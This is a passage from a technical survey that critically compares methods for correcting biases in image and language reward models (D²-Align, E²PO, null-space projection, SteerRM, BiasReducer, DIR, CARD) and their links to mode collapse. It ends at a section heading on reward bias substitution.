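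Shen and colleagues argue that the bias comes mainly from the image side of the reward model. Correcting the text embedding is consistent with this, because the correction adds a term, v · b, that depends only on the image. The method requires a reward model that compares separate text and image embeddings. Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ReNFT*, object that such methods depend on the reward model's architecture. A language reward model, for instance, processes the prompt and answer together and has no separate prompt embedding to shift, so a correction has to act on its hidden state.

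### Why would maximising the score remove a bias?

In the example that motivates D²-Align, adding "realistic" to a glossy picture's prompt lowers the picture's score. Stage 1 instead looks for the b that most raises the corrected reward of FLUX's own pictures. Its loss contains no human judgements or pairs of glossy and natural pictures, so nothing in it identifies the bias.

A simplified calculation suggests what stage 1 might find instead. Suppose b stays at right angles to all the prompts. Let s be the average HPS score of FLUX's pictures, and let m be their average embedding after removing any part that lies along the prompts. Stage 1 then maximises

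(s + 2 m · b) / √(1 + 4‖b‖²),

and the maximum is at b = m/(2s). In this idealised case b points towards whatever FLUX's pictures have in common regardless of the prompt.

The corrected reward would then include a bonus for resembling the average picture that FLUX produced before training. Pictures glossier than this average would lose some of the bonus, but so would pictures that differed from it in a good way. The vector would keep the policy close to the original generator, somewhat like a KL penalty, even if it contained no information about which features HPS-v2.1 overrates.

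Actual training may produce a different b, since b need not stay at right angles to the prompt embeddings and 3,000 steps may be too few to reach the maximum. The angle between b and FLUX's average embedding would show how closely the calculation matches training, but Chen and colleagues do not report it.

Their own answer comes from experiments in which they replaced b with hand-picked words for fidelity and aesthetics, or removed the correction altogether. The learned vector did better than either alternative on every metric they plotted, although they show the results only in a radar chart without numbers. They also tested versions of b from different points in stage 1, and the benefit became clear and stable after about 2,000 steps.

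This suggests that the optimisation finds something useful, but a vector taken early in stage 1 may be shorter and so apply a weaker correction. A random vector of the same length as the fully trained one would be a better control, because it would also dilute the HPS signal and might slow collapse for that reason alone. Only an advantage over the random vector would show that the learned direction matters.

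### Results on FLUX

D²-Align scored better than the original FLUX on all four metrics of DivGenBench, which measures variety in faces, styles, layouts and tones. The table also includes SRPO and a version of D²-Align that adds the CLIP score as a second reward.

| Policy | HPS | IDS (lower is more varied) | ASC | SDI | PVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
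| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| D²-Align with CLIP | 0.314 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

D²-Align trained on HPS alone raised HPS about two thirds as much as DanceGRPO did. When CLIP was added, it kept the variety but barely raised HPS.

Most of the scores that D²-Align did not train on also rose. ImageReward went from 1.670 for FLUX to 1.771 for D²-Align, PickScore from 0.240 to 0.246, CLIP from 0.315 to 0.323 and an aesthetic score from 6.417 to 6.450. Two measures of image quality rose slightly, but GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.636.

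The CLIP result is the most informative of these, because CLIP scores fell in both GRPO runs. ImageReward is less useful, since it also rose for the collapsed Flow-GRPO policy. PickScore was not fully held out, because Chen and colleagues chose ω = 1.5 based on its having the best HPS and PickScore results. All the results appear to come from one random seed.

Chen and colleagues also ran two studies with 20 raters each. In one, raters saw pictures from five models for 100 ordinary prompts and picked the best, without knowing which model made each picture. Random choice would give each model 20%. D²-Align got 48.2% of the overall votes, 61.7% for detail and 52.2% for matching the prompt. Its lead was much smaller on colour, where it got 29.0%, even though oversaturation is a known fault of policies trained on HPS-v2.1.

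In the other study, on requested variety, D²-Align came first in all four categories. It won 35.2% of the votes for identity and 37.3% for style, against about 23% for SRPO in each. For tone it won 33.7%, against 26.7% for FLUX. Each category had 20 sets of pictures and so at most 400 votes. With so few votes, a seven-point lead is less than two standard errors, and votes on the same pictures are not independent. The study is convincing evidence that D²-Align produces more variety than the collapsed GRPO policies, but it leaves some doubt about whether D²-Align improves on FLUX's tonal range.

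### Twenty steps against three hundred

D²-Align differs from the GRPO baselines in its reward, training algorithm and training length. The baselines ran for 300 steps, and D²-Align ran for 20 after learning b. These step counts exaggerate the difference, because a step of direct gradient training changes the generator more than a step of GRPO. But a policy that has moved less from FLUX usually keeps more of FLUX's variety, whatever reward it was trained on.

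SRPO maintains much of its variety without b. When Chen and colleagues trained it for 20 steps with its default settings, it beat FLUX on three of the four diversity metrics. Only its tonal spread was lower, at 0.352 compared with 0.408 for FLUX. Another method that trains briefly with direct gradients can therefore achieve most of D²-Align's diversity advantage over the GRPO policies.

SRPO also corrects the reward, though with words, so its results don't isolate the effect of a short run. It ended with a lower HPS score than FLUX, while D²-Align raised the score by 0.033. D²-Align's clearest advantage over SRPO is that it gained on HPS while keeping at least as much variety. However, a lower HPS score isn't necessarily a failure when the purpose is to stop the policy from optimizing for what HPS-v2.1 overrates.

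An experiment by Shen and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm. They trained FLUX with their direct gradient method, once on the ordinary HPS reward and once on the SRPO reward. The annotators who rated DanceGRPO's pictures also rated the pictures from both runs.

| Policy | Excellent for realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 8.2% | 5.3% |
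| Direct gradients, ordinary HPS | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Direct gradients, SRPO reward | 38.9% | 29.4% |

The algorithm alone did not preserve realism, and changing the reward made a large difference. The comparison is imperfect because the run on ordinary HPS used about three times as much computing time (16 GPU-hours against 5.3), and the comparison does not measure variety. It still supports the general idea of correcting the reward through its text embedding. The corresponding test of D²-Align is the ablation that removes b.

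Chen and colleagues also present D²-Align as more efficient than GRPO because it needs only 20 steps. That count excludes the 3,000 steps that stage 1 needs to learn b, each of which requires FLUX to generate a picture. A developer who trains several policies on the same reward might be able to learn b once and reuse it.

### Adding b to DanceGRPO

Adding b to DanceGRPO gives the cleanest evidence because it changes only the reward. Chen and colleagues used b from stage 1 and the same ω. When b is at right angles to the prompt's embedding, the constant denominator in the corrected reward cancels, and the advantages depend only on v · e + 2 v · b.

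The corrected policy ended with an HPS of 0.319, a gain only 18% as large as DanceGRPO's. Stopping ordinary DanceGRPO early could also have produced a policy with that score. The table's last column estimates that policy's metrics, assuming each one changed linearly as HPS rose from 0.310 to 0.361.

| Metric | FLUX | DanceGRPO | DanceGRPO with b | Estimate for early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
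| IDS (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.278 | 0.292 |
| ASC | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.205 | 0.170 |
| SDI | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.604 | 0.550 |
| PVS | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.437 | 0.382 |
| CLIP | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.417 | 6.068 | 6.353 | 6.355 |

On this estimate, early stopping would give almost exactly the same recovery in CLIP, GenEval and the aesthetic score. The smaller movement away from FLUX could explain the higher CLIP and aesthetic scores, which Chen and colleagues treat as signs of a shift towards real human preferences.

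The diversity results are harder to explain this way. All four are better than the estimate, and three are clearly better than FLUX's own. If variety only declines as DanceGRPO trains, no early checkpoint could match those three. Variety might rise before it falls, since SRPO's short run increased style coverage, but SRPO uses a different reward and algorithm.

Comparing the policies at equal HPS would settle this. One could run DivGenBench on a checkpoint from ordinary DanceGRPO that scores 0.319. One could also continue the corrected run until it reaches 0.361, if it can get there, and check whether its images are still varied. The second comparison puts the corrected policy at a disadvantage, because part of the HPS gain presumably comes from the bias that b is supposed to remove. A policy without the glossy finish should score lower on HPS at the same real quality, so the comparison also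 needs human ratings.

Moving b to another training algorithm shows that the vector is not tied to the direct gradient method, but the generator was still FLUX and the reward model was still HPS-v2.1. Using the same b to train a different generator would help distinguish the two explanations of what stage 1 learns. The vector should help the new generator if it captures a fault in HPS-v2.1, but would pull it towards FLUX's look if it captures FLUX's average picture.

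### Varying the generator's prompt embedding

A generator has its own text encoder, separate from the reward model's, and perturbing its embeddings has a different effect. *Embedding-perturbed Exploration Preference Optimization for Flow Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does this, called E²PO. All six researchers also worked on D²-Align.

The problem they address is that, as a policy converges, the group of images sampled for a prompt become alike, and so do their rewards. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, the learning signal from such a group fades. If it divides by the group's own standard deviation, it magnifies tiny differences. For example, rewards of 0.360, 0.361, 0.361 and 0.362 give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 3, 3 and 5. Training may then reinforce differences unrelated to quality.

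E²PO generates some of the images in each group from altered versions of the prompt. An online summary of the paper describes two phases. In the first, the generator stays frozen while the method learns several small changes to the embeddings of the prompt's content words. One part of the loss lowers the average cosine similarity between the altered prompts so that they differ from one another. The other keeps each one's similarity to the original near a set value, μ, with no penalty for small deviations, so that its meaning stays close to the original's.

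In the second phase, the policy generates images from the original prompt and the altered ones. The changes apply fully at the start of denoising, when the generator settles the overall composition, and then fade. Their weight is

γ = (σ − (1 − ρ)) / ρ, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where σ is the noise level and ρ sets how long the changes last. With ρ = 0.5, the weight is 1 at full noise, 0.5 at a noise level of 0.75, and 0 from 0.5 downwards. Without this fading, the pictures drifted from the prompt and developed artefacts.

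The method then updates the policy with DiffusionNFT, a training algorithm that moves it towards high-reward images and away from low-reward ones. The update treats every image as if it had come from the original prompt, so the policy can learn to produce from that prompt the kinds of high-reward images it generated from the altered ones.

The main experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on either GenEval or PickScore. In each comparison in the table, both methods used the same number of images per prompt, 48 for GenEval and 24 for PickScore. A lower IDS means more varied faces.

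| Training reward | Method | Reward reached | IDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 0.917 | 0.051 |
| GenEval | E²PO | 0.932 | 0.048 |
| PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 23.34 | 0.239 |
| PickScore | E²PO | 23.38 | 0.167 |

On PickScore, E²PO reached practically the same reward as DiffusionNFT, but its faces were much less similar to one another. Its gain in variety therefore did not come from optimising the reward less. The D²-Align experiments cannot rule out that explanation for D²-Align. On GenEval, face similarity differed little between E²PO and DiffusionNFT, but tonal spread was 0.322 with E²PO and 0.196 with DiffusionNFT, compared with 0.392 for the original model.

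E²PO doesn't alter the reward model, so it works with GenEval's rule-based reward, which has no text embedding to correct. Bao and colleagues' objection about the reward model's architecture therefore applies only to D²-Align, although they direct it at both methods. E²PO needs a separate set of changes for each training prompt, whereas D²-Align uses one vector for all of them.

E²PO is also limited because it leaves the reward unchanged. Any look that PickScore overrates still scores just as high, and the method only makes the policy sample more alternatives. After training on PickScore, faces were still far more alike than in the original model, whose IDS was 0.044. With GenEval as the reward, they were almost as varied as before training.

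## Removing known biases from a language reward model's representations

A language reward model has no separate prompt embedding for D²-Align to shift, but a correction can act on its last hidden state. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) do this for biases they name in advance, such as a preference for confident wording. For each bias, they estimate a direction in hidden-state space and remove it from the hidden state, without retraining the reward model.

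### From contrasting examples to a direction

The method needs two sets of answers that differ in one feature and in as little else as possible. For hedging, one set contains statements such as "The answer is 12", and the other contains the same statements introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The reward model processes both sets. The difference between their average hidden states, scaled to length 1, is the probe:

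p = (mean h with the feature − mean h without it) / (length of that difference).

Whatever the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, cancels out. For a new answer with hidden state h, the method subtracts the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p.

When α = 1, h′ is orthogonal to p. Null-space projection is named after the null space of p, the set of vectors orthogonal to p.

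When the score is a weighted sum w · h, as in the standard construction, changing the hidden state is equivalent to changing the weights:

w · h′ = w · h − α (w · p)(p · h).

The correction therefore subtracts one linear term from the score. D²-Align makes the same kind of change for images, but this method uses contrasting examples to determine the direction. The projection works whether the reward model overrates or underrates a feature, because w · p is positive in one case and negative in the other. It can't fully remove a bias that changes with the prompt or that isn't linear in the hidden state.

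Probes for different biases usually overlap, so subtracting several components at once removes the shared part more than once. Suppose p₁ = (1, 0), p₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0). The components of h along p₁ and p₂ are 5 and 3. The two directions span the whole plane, so removing both should leave (0, 0), but subtracting both components leaves (−1.8, −2.4). Fein and colleagues avoid this with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from p₂ its component along p₁ and rescales the rest to length 1. In the example, p₂ becomes (0, 1), and the projection leaves (0, 0).

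### When the projection also removes quality

Suppose the hidden state has only two coordinates, quality and length, and the reward is 2 × quality + length. The reward model scores a thorough answer, a brief one, and one that is no better than the brief one but heavily padded, and the padded answer gets the highest reward. If the contrasting examples differ only in length, the probe is (0, 1) and the corrected reward is 2 × quality, so the thorough answer gets the highest reward instead.

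Now suppose the long examples are also better because they explain more. On average they are 3 units better and 4 units longer, so the probe is p = (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8). Then w · p = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the corrected weights are (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

| Answer | Quality | Length | Original reward | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
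| Thorough | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Brief | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Padded | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 | −2.0 |

With the second probe, the padded answer scores lowest, as intended, but the brief answer now scores higher than the thorough one. The correction has cut the weight on quality by more than half and turned the preference for length into a penalty.

Well-matched examples don't always prevent the loss, because the network may represent quality and length along directions that are not at right angles. Suppose an extra unit of quality moves the hidden state by (1, 0) and an extra unit of length moves it by (0.6, 0.8). With the weights (2, 1), the reward is 2 × quality + 2 × length. Examples that differ only in length give the probe (0.6, 0.8), and removing that direction leaves a reward of 0.8 × quality. The reward now ranks responses correctly, but its weight on quality has fallen from 2 to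 0.8. Any other bias at right angles to the probe keeps its full weight, so it counts for 2.5 times as much relative to quality. This is one way that pressure can move from one bias to another.

### Length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork series, one from AllenAI, and an older one built on the DeBERTa language model. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Each test compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). A reward model without length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

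| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa did not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, and scored longer answers higher. The four newer models penalised verbosity, probably because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. The projection reduced both biases and barely changed accuracy on concise answers, except for DeBERTa.

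Before projection, the bias against hedging was large, with the hedge lowering accuracy on correct answers by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After projection, the drop was at most 1.8 points for any model. The correction may have gone slightly too far, because a reward model that can answer a question should still score the direct answer above the hedged one. Skywork-Llama did so on all the GSM8K questions it could answer before projection, but on only 60% of them afterwards.

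Results for position bias were mixed. In multiple-choice questions, the reward models' accuracy depended on whether the correct option was A, B, C or D. On GSM8K questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but stayed at about 7.7 for Skywork-Llama.

A test of stated confidence shows that projection can remove useful signal, as in the two-dimensional example. Fein and colleagues appended low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the level the reward model scored highest correlated with whether it had ranked the answers correctly. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full-strength projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength projection left it at 0.35. In Skywork-Llama, the direction evidently carried useful information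 about correctness as well as a general preference for confidence.

### Agreement with the user, and the style of particular models

The projection failed on sycophancy. In this test, the user suggests an answer, and the reward model scores replies that agree or disagree. The models followed wrong suggestions 24% to 63% of the time on questions they answered correctly without a suggestion. Removing the direction for agreement reduced agreement with wrong suggestions in many cases, but it also reduced agreement with right ones, because a single direction for agreement doesn't separate the two. On the BigBench questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B went from following wrong suggestions 37% of the time to 16%. But on questions where the model was wrong on its own and the user was right, it went from following the suggestion 57% of the time to 17%. On GSM8K, AllenAI's model followed wrong suggestions more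 often and right ones less often.

Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend on which language model a text resembles. They measured how much more likely an answer is under one language model than under a panel of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This bias is separate from the general preference for likely text that Zhang and colleagues studied, because comparing with a panel removes most of that preference's effect. A reward that favours one model's style could make a policy's style less varied. Fein and colleagues do not try to correct the bias, because they expect a single global direction to fail.

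They class length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases, and agreement and model style as high-complexity ones. As independent evidence, they trained a linear classifier to detect each feature from the hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with the feature above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Across reward models, the second classifier's AUC was between 0.51 and 0.77 for length and between 0.53 and 0.62 for style. By this test, removing one direction hides style at least as well as length. The first classifier detected style less reliably than length, so the two features differ, but the result does not show that style is harder to remove.

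### What the correction costs

Removing the directions for all these low-complexity biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. AllenAI's model lost the most, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction does not significantly harm the reward, but their statistical test only rules out a loss of five points or more. Five points is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the RewardBench2 leaderboard, so a serious loss could pass the test.

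Their closest experiment to policy training was best-of-64 selection, in which a fixed language model writes 64 answers to each prompt and the reward model picks one. On GSM8K, the projection raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less.

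On general requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the projection reduced the average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 in absolute value. An earlier statistical correction almost eliminated the correlation across all prompts pooled together, but left it at 0.12 within prompts. The within-prompt correlation matters for GRPO because GRPO compares only outputs for the same prompt. When judged with an adjustment for length, answers chosen with the projection beat those chosen by the original reward model in more than half of comparisons for four reward models, but in only 46% for AllenAI's. The probes for this test came from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt, not from matched rewrites, so they may have mixed quality with length, as in the table of three answers.

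### SteerRM: switching off learned features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single probe with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Individual features often respond to something recognisable, such as the double asterisks that mark bold text. Because these dictionaries already exist for Llama and Gemma models, SteerRM requires no new training.

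SteerRM targets a preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. A language model writes 500 answers with Markdown and a copy of each with the same words but no Markdown. For every feature in the first ten layers, SteerRM computes the average difference in activation between the two versions and divides it by a measure of how much that difference varies. This favours features that respond to formatting strongly and consistently. When the reward model scores a new answer, SteerRM sets the top ten features by this ratio to zero and passes the reconstructed hidden states to the next layer. Most of the formatting features are in layers 1 to 3, well before the last hidden state, which Fein and colleagues modify.

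Sun and colleagues evaluated SteerRM on RM-Bench. The wrong answer has fancier formatting in the benchmark's Hard split, the right answer does in the Easy split, and the formats match in the Normal split. A reward model that ignored formatting would score about the same on all three. Across six reward models, SteerRM raised accuracy by 7.3 points on Hard and lowered it by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The results for one Skywork model, in percent, also include a simpler method that subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states in each target layer.

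| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Subtracting the average difference | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |
| SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |

Subtraction produced the highest Hard score by reversing the bias, so plain answers usually won whether or not they were right. Hard accuracy alone can't show whether a method removed the bias or reversed it.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the failure of subtraction that effective debiasing requires sparse features. But the subtraction they tested differs from null-space projection because it removes the same vector from every answer, whether or not the answer contains any formatting. At the last hidden state, this would lower every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. In earlier layers, it shifts the representations of plain answers to values that may not have occurred in training.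 Null-space projection removes only the component of each answer's representation that lies along the bias direction, and it reduced average accuracy by less than a point in Fein and colleagues' tests.

Sparse features can also encode quality. When Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in the Skywork model and switched them off in Tulu, another Llama-based reward model, accuracy on Hard rose from 33.9% to 62.3%. But accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal, where formatting gives neither answer an advantage. Switching off features identified in Tulu itself hardly changed the Normal score. The dictionary appears to transfer between reward models better than the choice of which features to switch off.

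### BiasReducer: coordinates with assigned meanings

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) assigns meanings to features during training, whereas in SteerRM someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. It trains an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder on differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers, and reserves one coordinate for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

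The method uses two kinds of evidence to tie each coordinate to its attribute. The length coordinate, for example, must track differences in word count between ordinary answers and move in the right direction when a rewrite makes an answer longer or shorter. Another coordinate absorbs changes common to all rewrites, which keeps side effects of rewriting from being treated as attributes. On held-out data, the correlation between coordinates and attributes averaged 0.55, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder using the best-matching coordinate for each attribute.

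BiasReducer edits the reward model's final weights. For each attribute it computes C, the covariance between the hidden state and the attribute's coordinate over ordinary answers, and sets

w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C.

At λ = 1, this is null-space projection with C in place of the probe, and the new score has no linear correlation with the coordinate on the training data. A larger λ reverses the correlation. The method uses the λ that changes scores the most while lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by at most two points. For a new set of answers, it selects up to four attributes without using data on which answers people preferred. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with each and by how much each edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks.

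A single edit along the covariance direction C raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on three benchmarks, compared with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points for the direction that the decoder uses for the same coordinate. But C includes everything that tends to accompany an attribute in ordinary answers. If longer answers are usually more thorough, C contains some thoroughness, like the (0.6, 0.8) probe. The controlled rewrites establish what the coordinate means but do not remove this overlap from the direction, so the two-point limit on lost accuracy is the main safeguard.

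The next table gives the average accuracy of five reward models, in percent. The retrained version is trained further on extra preference pairs that the RRM method builds from the existing data.

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained with RRM | BiasReducer, up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

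The gains on the first two benchmarks may overstate the improvement. In every Arena-StyleConflict pair, the answer people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100%. A preference for less formatting would similarly raise scores on RM-Bench Hard, and ruling out a reversed bias would require results on the Easy and Normal splits.

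Liu and colleagues trained policies on the corrected reward using GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Mistral. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers.

| Policy | Training reward | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
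| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

With the corrected reward, both policies produced shorter and less sycophantic answers than with the original reward, at equal or higher quality. This is better evidence than the pairwise benchmarks, because a reward that merely favoured short answers would probably have reduced length further or lowered quality. However, the judge is also a language model and may share some of the reward model's preferences.

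### Retraining with an information penalty

Retraining can change the geometry of a reward model's hidden states, including any overlap between quality and a bias, while editing leaves it as it is. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes DIR, which trains a reward model to predict people's choices while minimizing the information its hidden states carry about a named bias.

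DIR measures this with mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is zero only when the variables are independent, so it captures non-linear relationships that a correlation can miss. Because DIR can't compute it exactly, it trains a small classifier to estimate an upper bound. For length bias, each pair of answers has a label for whether the preferred answer is the longer one. The classifier tries to predict the label from the difference between the two hidden states, and the reward model pays a penalty equal to the average over pairs of

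log q(true label) − average of log q(label) over all labels in the batch,

where q is the classifier's probability for the pair. If half the labels are "longer" and the classifier gives each true label 90%, the penalty is −0.11 − (−1.20), or about 1.1. If the classifier can only guess, the penalty is zero. The two networks take turns, with the classifier learning to detect the bias and the reward model learning to hide it. The estimate is reliable only if the classifier is good enough to find the information that remains.

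DIR therefore requires a bias that someone can name and label, but the bias need not be linear. It uses the weight on its penalty to handle the overlap between the bias and quality. Li and colleagues note that annotators prefer informative answers, which tend to be longer. A reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would have to contain some information about length, so a heavy penalty must sacrifice some quality.

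On RM-Bench, DIR lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.53 to 0.47. It did much better against formatting biases that the researchers had planted in the training labels. An ordinary reward model scored the bold version of a response above the plain version 89% of the time, and DIR reduced this to 51%. For lists, the figure fell from 92.5% to 52%. Accuracy rose on three parts of RewardBench but fell on the fourth from 98.3% to 93.0%. To test sycophancy, the researchers inserted "Yes, you are right" into 40% of the training examples, mostly in preferred answers, and then added the phrase to wrong answers in the test set. Accuracy on this test was 88.6% with DIR and 82.6% without it.

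Li and colleagues also trained policies with PPO on the length-corrected reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained this way averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline and 63.9% for the best of the other length corrections. About three quarters of the gain over the baseline came from one benchmark, TriviaQA, where the score rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. On the ArenaHard requests, the policy won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline, and its answers averaged 679 tokens instead of 754.

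### Causal models and guarantees

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when quality can in principle be separated from spurious features. They assume that a text is generated from hidden factors by a one-to-one, possibly nonlinear function. The spurious factors depend on a known attribute S, such as whether the answer opens by agreeing with the user, and the other factors are independent of S. Their first theorem shows that if every event involving the spurious factors changes in probability for some change in S, then a model that reproduces the distribution of the data recovers the independent factors, up to a one-to-one transformation. A reward model trained on those factors therefore can't respond to S.

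The theorem guarantees that the method preserves everything independent of the spurious attribute S. That includes everything people care about only if quality is also independent of S. If S is length and detailed answers are longer, then detail depends on S, and the method discards it along with the padding.

The second theorem applies even when no one can name the bias. It uses several labellers, each of whom responds to some of the hidden factors through a linear reward. If the labellers and texts vary enough, one can recover the factors that all the labellers respond to. These are the genuine factors if every labeller responds to all the genuine factors and no spurious factor influences every labeller. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe would break the last condition, because a taste for familiar text shared by all labellers would count as quality. The method would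 also drop any preference that only some labellers hold, although such preferences are a reason to want varied outputs.

The experiments cover only the case where S is known. The method, CARD, trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a set of factors and reconstructs the text from them. Training penalizes dependence between S and the factors to be kept. On synthetic data, the recovered factors matched the true ones with an R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The tests on text used BERT and GPT-2, which are small, old networks, and measured the worst accuracy as the link between the bias and the right answer varied.

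| Reward model | Sycophancy | Misleading concept in shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD was the only method clearly better than random scores on both tests, but it was still wrong more than a third of the time. On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on all of the autoencoder's factors, including the spurious ones, scored 0.55, so most of CARD's gain over the ordinary model came from using the autoencoder rather than from separating its factors. Separating them had a clearer effect on a direct measure of bias, which was 0.15 with the independent factors and 0.42 with all of them.

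CRM, in the second row, is a causal reward model by Wang and colleagues. It penalises the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions, to make the reward model's behaviour invariant to a specified attribute, and it needs no model of how texts are produced. The penalty can capture non-linear dependence, but Li and colleagues object that it may be too strict and give similar scores to answers that really differ. They did not test CRM because its code was not public, and Ng and colleagues compared it only as a scorer, so neither study shows how a policy trained against it would behave.

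### The untested link to mode collapse

Only two of the five methods in the next table have results for policies trained on the corrected reward, and those results do not include measurements of output diversity.

| Method | Bias named in advance | Form of bias it can remove | Policy training | Measured on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | Yes | Linear in the last hidden state | None, only best-of-64 | – |
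| SteerRM | Yes | A few learned features in early layers | None | – |
| BiasReducer | Seven candidates, selected for each dataset | Linear in the last hidden state | GRPO | Quality, verbosity, sycophancy, length |
| DIR | Yes, with labels | Any dependence the classifier can detect | PPO | Benchmark accuracy, win rate, length |
| CARD | Yes, in the experiments | Any, if the theorem's conditions hold | None | – |

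The link between these corrections and mode collapse is therefore untested. Average length does not measure diversity, since a policy can produce shorter answers that all follow the same plan.

There is reason to expect that removing a reward bias would affect mode collapse, because the target distribution magnifies gaps in reward exponentially. If a correction removed a bias towards long answers, the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one would return to what they were in the reference model, so the policy would no longer collapse onto long answers because of that bias. It could still lose variety among answers of the same length, and a correction that reversed the bias could make it collapse onto short answers.

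Diversity might also increase because the projection shrinks the differences between rewards. In Fein and colleagues' experiments, removing several directions at once cut the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers from 10.7 to 5.5 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Halving every gap would have the same effect on the target policy as doubling β. The policy would stay closer to the reference model and keep more of its variety, even if the projection had removed only useful signal. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would cancel a uniform change of scale, but training with PPO on raw scores would not.

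## When correcting one bias strengthens another

A reward model usually has several biases, and correcting one leaves the others in place. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that training then pushes the policy towards the remaining biases, an effect they call reward bias substitution. For example, if a reward model overrates both long answers and confident ones, a penalty on length may lead to short, overconfident answers.

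### A length penalty that raised confidence

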